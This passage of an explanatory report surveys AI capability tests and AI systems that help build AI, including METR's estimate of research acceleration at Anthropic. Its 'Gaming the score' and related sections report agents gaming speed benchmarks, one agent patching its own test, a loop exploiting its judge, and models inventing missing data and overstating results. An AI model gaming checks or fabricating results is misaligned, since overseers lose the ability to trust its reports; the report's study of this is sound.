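The two groups also differ over what counts as part of the machine. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they accept that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues regard many such additions as workarounds that disguise a weakness. An assistant that looks up its notes on yesterday's conversation might do well on DeepMind's memory tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues would still want to know whether it had learned anything. For judging whether AI can do research, DeepMind's approach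 seems more useful, because relying on notes doesn't make a discovery less valuable.

### Games without instructions

The best result on ARC-AGI-3, the newest in a series of tests from the organisation ARC Prize, depended heavily on what was counted as part of the machine. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and how the objects behave, and then plan a way to win. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs. ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, and GPT-5.5, one of the best models that spring, scored below 1%.

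ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With OpenAI's own harness, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, its best score was 99.9%. So a good part of Astra's apparent reasoning limit was a limit on what it could remember during a game.

Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. On 96% of levels, Astra with OpenAI's harness used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. On average, it used about half as many. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need far more trial and error than people even when it won. The result also suggests that the best models would now have little trouble with the adaptation task GPT-5 failed in 2025. People are still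 cheaper, since ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 for each game they attempted, while Astra's best run cost roughly $19,000 for the set of games.

Human scores in such comparisons need careful interpretation. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scoring originally compared AI with the second-best human on each level, which in at least one case rewarded a lucky early choice. On the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, a human score of 100% meant only that two or more people had solved at least part of each task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that no individual is known to have scored 100% on the tasks used to rank AI systems. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all of ARC-AGI-3 may likewise refer to people collectively.

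ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. Unlike an office or a hospital, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect.

### Predicting what people will do

All these tests reward correct answers, but people also make mistakes in regular ways, and some psychologists want a model that reproduces the mistakes too. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes one called Centaur. Binz and colleagues wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. They then trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to predict the choices. The experiments covered more than 60,000 people and over ten million choices.

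Centaur predicted the behaviour of people whose data it hadn't been trained on better than specialised psychological models did in nearly every experiment. It kept its advantage when the researchers changed a task's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, or changed a task's structure. Training also made its internal activity a better predictor of people's brain scans, although the training data included no scans.

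Critics replied that a model can predict behaviour without producing it in the way a mind does. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a test of short-term memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur repeated as many as 256. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for several experiments with an order to give the same response every time. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur largely kept predicting what people had chosen under the original instructions. It seems to have learned patterns in the answers that don't depend on understanding the task.

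In the terms used earlier for copies of brains, Centaur simulates human choices but doesn't emulate the process behind them. It can still be useful to psychologists. Binz and colleagues used it to find choices that it had predicted but a simple theory of decision-making had missed, and then improved the theory until it predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. A psychologist can read and test the improved theory. The dispute has little bearing on self-improvement, because an automated researcher doesn't have to make the mistakes that a human one would.

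### Mathematics

In 2026 AI began to solve problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with some quantity becoming infinite. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that such a flow can break down, including a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

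OpenAI had the system try all six Millennium Prize problems that were still open, and one of its researchers said they hadn't expected it to solve any. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000, which exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. That amounts to at most a century of continuous work by one agent. This scale makes the result hard to compare with one person's ability, though a human team of that size could hardly have coordinated so quickly.

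It is also unclear how much the system relied on human work. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to OpenAI, its researchers and agents saw none of this work before the pair released it. But the company could not rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models.

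The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. In August Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that its model Claude had raised the known minimum share of these points that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. Three months later Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the whole hypothesis. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof includes millions of lines of Lean code and more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost fourteen years to read at fifty pages a day.

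The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that even a machine that could prove anything would leave much of mathematics undone. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, he points out that mathematicians once spent perhaps half their working lives on calculations that computers now do, and that nobody thinks this ended the subject. Computers may also take over proof without ending mathematics. Ord sees choosing which questions to ask and inventing new fields as higher-level work than proof.

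Choosing questions is hard because there are so many. The statements that would fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe, so a machine that settled one every microsecond would almost never reach an interesting one. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without looking through the bad ones. Ord adds that a well-chosen yes-or-no question contains all the information in the eventual theorem except one bit, the answer. New fields are rarer still. Euclid could have grasped the basic ideas of curved or four-dimensional geometry in an afternoon, but mathematicians took another two thousand years to develop them.

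Ord finds very little evidence on whether AI can do such things. There is no good benchmark for asking questions, so developers have no obvious way to train the skill. Ord wrote this in August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs appeared, but both proofs answer famous questions that people had already asked.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, accepts Ord's description but argues that if AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask deep questions, it can achieve a lot by working only on well-defined problems. Patel also argues that the missing skills matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, and often care about a conjecture mainly for the theory it might inspire. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change to its training recipe produces a better model, and can be satisfied with an answer that nobody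 fully understands. This doesn't refute Ord's point about mathematics. The argument about AI research is plausible, but it depends on how much of that research consists of well-defined problems.

### Forecasting

Forecasting contests come closer to everyday judgement. The questions are about real events, the evidence is incomplete, and a model can't have memorised the answers because nobody knows them yet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026.

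Individually, the best people still have a slight edge, since four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another test against people with exceptional records. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) records that a bot was in first place in August in the summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* later reported that AI systems had taken the top two places. Winning a large contest takes luck as well as skill, so the team comparisons are probably better evidence. They suggest that AI has roughly caught up with expert forecasters but not clearly overtaken them.

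De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written only a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he has changed his mind. But in these contests somebody else writes the questions and sets the date when each will have a definite answer, while a manager has to work out what the company should be worrying about without that help.

### Learning on the job

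The clearest ability AI still lacks is getting steadily better at a job by doing it. A person's brain may change slightly within a day of making a mistake. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it works out during a task exists only in the text it is working from. That text is lost when the task ends unless the software running the model saves it.

Developers work around this with notes, searchable records and models that can take in very long texts. These help a lot within a task, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that they will be enough for work that builds on weeks of experience. Long texts take a lot of computation to process and can overload the model's attention. Notes also preserve facts better than skills, just as reading a diary of someone's piano lessons doesn't teach you to play. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest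 that a lasting memory might be an extra module that keeps adjusting the weights as the system gains experience.

Patel has long argued that this gap explains why models that do so well on tests haven't taken over office work. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. An editor gradually learns which pauses a host likes to keep and which jokes fall flat, and applies this to the next episode without being told. Developers also have no automatic way to grade an edit, so they can't train the skill as they train mathematics. Patel thinks current AI is still worse than people at almost everything, if one counts all the work people do and not just the parts that are easy to check.

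Physical skill hardly appears in these comparisons. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out because they want to measure only mental ability, so a system could score 100% on their scale without any physical skill. DeepMind's list includes movement but has no results yet. Robots remain clumsier than people in unfamiliar surroundings. Improving software requires little physical skill, but nursing, plumbing and much laboratory work require a great deal.

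## How AI systems are used to improve AI systems

AI companies already use AI at nearly every stage of building the next model, but they don't yet automate the whole process. Following one improvement from first idea to finished model makes it easier to see what people still do.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company wants its models to train faster. Someone has to pick that goal, think of a change that might help (such as a different way of setting the initial weights), and write the code. The company then trains two small models, one with the change and one without it. If the change helps, the company adds it to its training code. After many rounds like this, the company trains a large new model, which can help with the next set of changes.

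Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed account of who does what at a leading company:

| Step | Who does it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choose a goal | Mostly people |
| Propose a change | People and AI, or AI alone in some projects |
| Write the code | Mostly AI |
| Run the experiment | AI can do it at least as well as skilled people if the experiment is well specified |
| Judge the result | Automatic tests where they exist, otherwise mostly people |
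| Keep or discard the change | A fixed rule in small experiments, AI and human reviewers for a company's main code |
| Train the successor | People direct it and AI does parts of the work |

In one project, Anthropic gave AI agents all the middle steps of the research, including designing every experiment, while people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only teacher available is a weaker model that makes mistakes. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the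 size that Anthropic sells.

Choosing goals is hard to hand over to AI systems, partly because there is no quick way to test whether a goal was a good one. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals that expert reviewers had already rated for soundness, and the models were consistently too optimistic. The experiment covered only the easier half of the job, because the models did not have to write the proposals themselves.

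### What the systems improve, and who checks them

The 1,250 papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues fall into four technical groups, plus 60 papers on theory, limits and safety.

| What improves | Papers | Example | What happens to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use | 393 | An agent revises its answer or edits its own harness | A better answer helps once, while a better harness lasts |
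| Learned policy (what training has taught the model to do) | 340 | A model trains on those of its own solutions that turned out correct | It stays in the weights |
| The evaluator | 318 | A model learns to grade work more accurately | It helps every system that uses the grader |
| The research process | 139 | Agents devise new training algorithms | It can help many later models |

The survey also sorts systems by how much people are involved. In the most closely supervised systems, a person reviews every change. In most of the published work, an automatic signal selects the changes, while people audit the outcome and decide what to release. Closed-loop systems run without any human review.

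Closed loops are rare, but Chen and colleagues describe one that covered much of model development. A system called A-Evolve-Training spent several weeks improving a pretrained language model with 30 billion weights. It proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, all without human help. After four rounds it scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87. People had set the objective and the range of changes the system could try.

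How well a loop works seems to depend heavily on how it checks its results. Chen and colleagues rank proof-checking software as the most reliable check, followed by running code against tests, then a model trained to judge, and last a model's own confidence in its answer. They found that systems with stronger checks showed more convincing improvement, though they describe this as a pattern in the papers and not a measured law.

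In an experiment with the weakest kind of check, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new content per round fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. A single check against outside evidence in the third round was enough to raise the amount of new content again.

Agents are also poor at writing down lessons for themselves. On one benchmark, instructions written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, but those written by language models made no measurable difference.

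### From proof to trial and error

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber produced the classic theoretical design, the Gödel machine, in the 2000s. It is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. It starts with a formal description of its own code, its hardware, its surroundings and its goal, and searches for proofs about them. It makes a change only once it has proved that

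expected utility with the change > expected utility without it

where utility is a number that measures how well the machine achieves its goal. If the formal description is accurate, the machine never makes a change that it should have expected to be harmful.

A Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change would be beneficial. Nobody has built a useful one, because, as *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out, such proofs are generally impractical. An engineer who thinks a new training method will help can't prove it, and has to train a model to find out. Gödel's theorem adds a more basic limit, since the machine may be unable to prove that some beneficial changes are beneficial.

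The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, tests changes to its own code instead of requiring proof that they are improvements. It is a coding agent that runs on an existing language model. The agent reads its own code, writes a modified version of itself and tries that version on programming problems. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions, not just the best one, because a mediocre version may contain an idea that becomes useful several changes later.

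"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" reports that a coding agent that rewrites its own code raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second coding benchmark. The improved agents also outperformed the original when run with other language models, so the changes weren't useful only with one model. But the language model's weights never changed. The design also assumes that an agent that is better at fixing ordinary software will be better at improving itself, which is plausible because the agent is itself software, but may not hold for long.

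### Improving the parts of training

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, searches for better programs. Language models write variations on a program, an automatic evaluator scores each one, and the best become starting points for further variations. It can work on any problem whose answers a computer can score, including problems in AI development. Chen and colleagues regard it as the clearest case of AI output feeding back into AI development, because Google used its results to schedule work in data centres, simplify chip circuits and speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on a chip.

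DeepMind reported that one of these kernels became 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it slightly sped up the training of the same family of models it depends on.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published a much simpler system called autoresearch. An agent edits a file to improve a single score, with a fixed time limit for each experiment (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). Karpathy ran it for two days on 630 lines of code that train a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept 20.

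Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model, with 24 layers instead of 12. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the time needed to train it to the standard of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Some of the changes corrected Karpathy's oversights. For example, the code lacked a multiplier in the attention mechanism, which controls how strongly each word affects the model's reading of the others. Without the multiplier, the model spread its attention too thinly.

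Critics told Karpathy that researchers had automated this kind of tuning for years, under the name AutoML. Karpathy replied that his agent was far more powerful than older methods such as neural architecture search, because it could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. Kahn explains that AutoML systems tend to choose their changes by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, so the difference is real. But Kahn also points out that autoresearch isn't self-improvement in the full sense, because the agent was improving a different and much smaller model. Karpathy expects every leading AI company to scale the method up, with many agents testing ideas on small models and moving the best ones to larger models. He calls this "just engineering", but admits that the code for training a leading model is far more complex.

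### An agent that improves research agents

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, comes closer to the full loop because it improves an AI research agent. Srikanth and colleagues built it from two nested loops. In the inner loop, the research agent works on tasks such as training a model to a target or improving another agent's harness, with a fixed budget for each. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the research agent's code and past results and rewrites the code. The system then runs the new version on all the tasks and grades it by its average score on data that the research agent never saw. The system keeps the rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far.

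Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two repeat runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

The accepted changes were ones a good engineer might try. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, so it could use its whole budget refining one idea. The final version divides its effort among five strategies, from cautious edits to complete rewrites, and regularly tries a different strategy on the current best solution. It also gives the language model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the whole history. On two of the benchmarks, the summaries made the typical prompt about fifty times shorter, which leaves more of the budget for new attempts.

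Picking the highest of many noisy grades makes progress look somewhat better than it is, so the results on new tasks matter more. Srikanth and colleagues tested the final agent on four benchmarks that weren't used to select it, and it matched or beat the human-built agent on all of them. Some of the largest gains came in weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the original tasks. However, an earlier version from the same run did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

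It is less clear that the process was recursive, because the human-built agent did all the rewriting in the main run, rather than any of the improved agents. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a useful standard. A system has made a recursive gain if it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one successor to the next.

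In what amounts to a first test of this, Srikanth and colleagues put an improved agent in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the human-built one in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent got near its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs are too few to rule out luck, and more would have been very expensive. So AIDE² has shown that AI can build a better AI researcher, but not yet that this researcher is better at building the next one. It also remains unknown whether progress in such a loop would speed up or fade.

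### What the companies report

The public experiments use small models or don't change the model's weights, and the most advanced work happens inside companies that publish only part of it. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs that coding agent, hadn't written any code for more than two months.

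Writing code is only one part of AI research and development, so Anthropic also estimates how much of the overall work Claude does. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the result in September. On the scale Anthropic uses, from the research group Epoch AI, AI leads a task if it does most of the work from general instructions while a person supervises. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

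To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. This makes the index less trustworthy than if outsiders had rated the tasks, because a model may overrate work done by AI models like itself. Still, the rating method alone probably can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

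Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. In August Anthropic still didn't believe that AI had doubled the speed of research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

OpenAI's public account contains less measurable information. In Nolan's report, some OpenAI engineers say AI writes all their code, but their statements can't establish a figure for the whole company. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that a December 2025 OpenAI post described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

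### Gaming the score

A loop improves whatever its score measures, which may not be what its designers wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing the intended job any better.

Srikanth and colleagues measured this with a task that AIDE² had not trained on. The agents had to write faster kernels, and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train real neural networks and checked how much of the speed-up remained. The original agent gamed the score in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32% and the human-built agent in 39%. The improvement is encouraging, particularly as nobody had selected for it, but a third is still a lot. Srikanth and colleagues couldn't tell which of the rewrites caused the improvement.

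Hiding part of the test helps, because an agent can't aim directly at a score it never sees. But the agent may be able to change the test. One of the scoring programs for AIDE² crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent patched it to prevent this. The repair was sensible, but an agent that can repair its own test could presumably also make the test easier.

Gaming can also be gradual. When developers train a model to score well with a judge that is itself a trained model, the quality of its work at first rises with the score. If they continue for long enough, quality falls while the score keeps rising, because the model has begun to exploit the judge's mistakes. Something similar happened to A-Evolve-Training, whose internal score reached record highs while its results on the outside test stayed flat. The system detected the mismatch and began to count a high internal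 score against a candidate. Chen and colleagues consider this important because most loops depend on people to catch such problems.

In research, the equivalent of gaming is fabricating a result. Chen and colleagues tested seven leading models in situations where the only honest response was to admit failure. The models failed the test 34.2% of the time. When the data they needed were missing, all seven made some up, though some of them disclosed it. Removing the pressure to finish made them much more likely to disclose the invented data, but they still invented it.

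A fixed test can stop being useful even if nobody games it. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that once an agent has learned everything such a test can distinguish, its improvement slows or stalls. The Cambridge researchers and their collaborators therefore let the tests evolve along with the agents. This may let the agents keep improving, but it removes the fixed standard that would show whether they were still getting better at anything people care about.

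### Training on its own errors

A different problem arises when a model learns from its own output. Suppose a model answers questions, grades its answers by how confident it is in them, and then trains on those with the highest grades. The same model writes and grades the answers, so it can miss its own mistakes. If it is confident in a wrong answer, it will give that answer a high grade, train on it and become more confident still.

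Repeated training on generated text can also cause model collapse, in which rare information disappears first. Suppose one passage in every hundred mentions a rare disease, and a model reproduces this rate perfectly. If its successor trains on 100 of its passages, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the successor can't generate text about the disease, and neither can any later generation. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain a vast number of rare facts, and each generation may lose some of them.

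Developers can prevent much of this by mixing in text written by people, or by keeping only answers that pass an outside check. AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules determined who had won. But a sound check isn't always enough. Chen and colleagues cite a study of models learning to write code, in which the share of problems solved on the first try rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, even though the tests were sound throughout. They conclude that loops with no outside information degrade, and that practical systems don't need to run without it. Nobody has yet worked out how much outside information these loops need.

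## How well AI does AI research, and how much it speeds it up

AlphaEvolve, autoresearch and AIDE² all worked to improve a score that people had chosen in advance. A lot of AI research has no such score. Someone has to think of an idea nobody has tried, decide what evidence would settle a question and notice when a line of work isn't making progress. Two tests from 2026 suggest that AI does these things badly on its own. Even so, an internal Anthropic investigation that year found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and that AI was probably the main reason.

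### Inventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and neither model had seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

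Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. This may be worse than the low scores for a company that wants to hand over its research to AI, because somebody has to check the work before anyone can use it.

Two newer models did better, but neither fully solved the task. Both already knew of the human method, so they weren't really inventing anything. Tests of this kind don't stay useful for long, because a good method soon gets into the text that developers use to train the next models.

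The standard is also high. Thousands of researchers try out ideas, and the methods that become well known are the most successful ones. Most human researchers would probably fall well short too if they had to invent the best recent method from scratch, so GPT-5.6 Sol's result doesn't mean it is 15% as good as a researcher.

### Answering the questions of unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a broader test. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet been made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, a computer and web access. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed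 the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

This has some advantages over sending AI-written papers to a conference, as a few developers have done. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that get in.

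The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. They rated originality higher, giving one paper 3 out of 4. The agents had started with ideas close to the human authors' ideas. They then tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak evidence against the ideas as a substantive finding.

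The agents also handled criticism badly. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get regular reviews from other AI tools and from a copy of themselves. In dozens of rounds, these AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and carrying on. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent, and their papers exceeded the conference's length limit.

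So the agents had the time, the money and the right advice, but lacked the judgement to use them. A supervisor who checked their work on the second day could have told them to find better data.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. To check whether the software around the model caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, and the model failed in nearly all the same ways. They planned further runs with newer models, which may do better.

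### METR's investigation at Anthropic

A company can benefit from AI that does research poorly on its own, because the company's researchers can supply the judgement. The benefit can be measured by how fast the company's models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

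A news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), describes how METR carried out the study. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data.

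The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR worked out how fast the score had risen since October 2025 and divided this by the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The answer was 1.9, which means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Other ways of doing the calculation give different answers:

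| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

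Including unreleased models changes the estimate a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump in ability when Claude Mythos appeared, with no other change of pace. That explanation doesn't fit once internal models are included.

All of this concerns well-specified tasks, which a program or another language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report on the findings, includes the caveat that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. The caveat matters because the messy parts were where the agents in the study of unpublished papers failed.

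METR then asked how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. But those models first came out in late 2024, within METR's comparison period, so their arrival doesn't easily explain why the pace rose again a year later.

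Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose the removal, and it says much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Members of the team also disagreed about some of the conclusions. METR's full case is presumably stronger than the published one, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

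Anthropic's figures give the estimate some support. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below two, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was only just below two. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

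In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

A doubling was more than some well-informed observers had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

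### How much faster the researchers must be working

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the evidence that Anthropic removed.

One reason is that better research mainly raises algorithmic efficiency, which is only one of the two factors in effective compute. At DeepMind's growth rates, physical compute grows 3.75-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 11.25-fold. To double that pace, effective compute would have to grow by two years' worth in one year, which is 11.25², or about 127-fold. If physical compute still grows only 3.75-fold, efficiency has to grow about 34-fold. That would have taken 3.2 years at the old rate, so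 efficiency must improve 3.2 times as fast as before.

Using another estimate, that efficiency was already growing sixfold a year, lowers the answer from 3.2 to 2.7. Cotra puts it at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The other reason is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra combines labour and compute with a Cobb-Douglas formula, a type of equation that economists have used since the 1920s to relate output to inputs:

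P = A × L^a × C^(1−a)

P is the rate at which efficiency improves, L is research labour, C is the compute available for experiments and A is a constant. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much labour matters compared with compute. Doubling both inputs doubles P. Doubling labour alone multiplies P by 2^a, which is less than two, because there is no extra compute to test the extra ideas.

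Cotra treats labour and compute as equally important, so a is ½ and P rises with the square root of labour. If compute for experiments stays the same, labour has to increase fourfold to double P and ninefold to triple it. These two figures give Cotra's estimate that AI would have to multiply research labour by roughly four to nine to double overall progress.

Cotra thinks the uplift needed today is higher still, perhaps about ten, because good ideas get harder to find. After several months of faster progress, Anthropic's researchers have already made many of the easier improvements, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour than it did at first. Hiring and growth in compute used to make up for this, but the number of human researchers is still growing at about its old rate.

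An uplift of ten, in Cotra's sense, is like giving a researcher ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Ten people working for one day would rarely get as much done as one person with ten days, because they have to divide the work and keep one another informed. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring any number of people.

The estimate is sensitive to the exponent. Greenblatt uses 0.55 for labour, which lowers the range from 4–9 to about 3.5–7.4. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, guessed in July that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 3.5. However, Kwa (2026) notes that colleagues disagree with some of the assumptions behind this work.

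If Cotra is right, Anthropic has also passed a threshold in its own safety policy. The policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra believes METR's findings show that both conditions are met. Anthropic was more cautious, writing in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

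### Whether extra compute explains part of it

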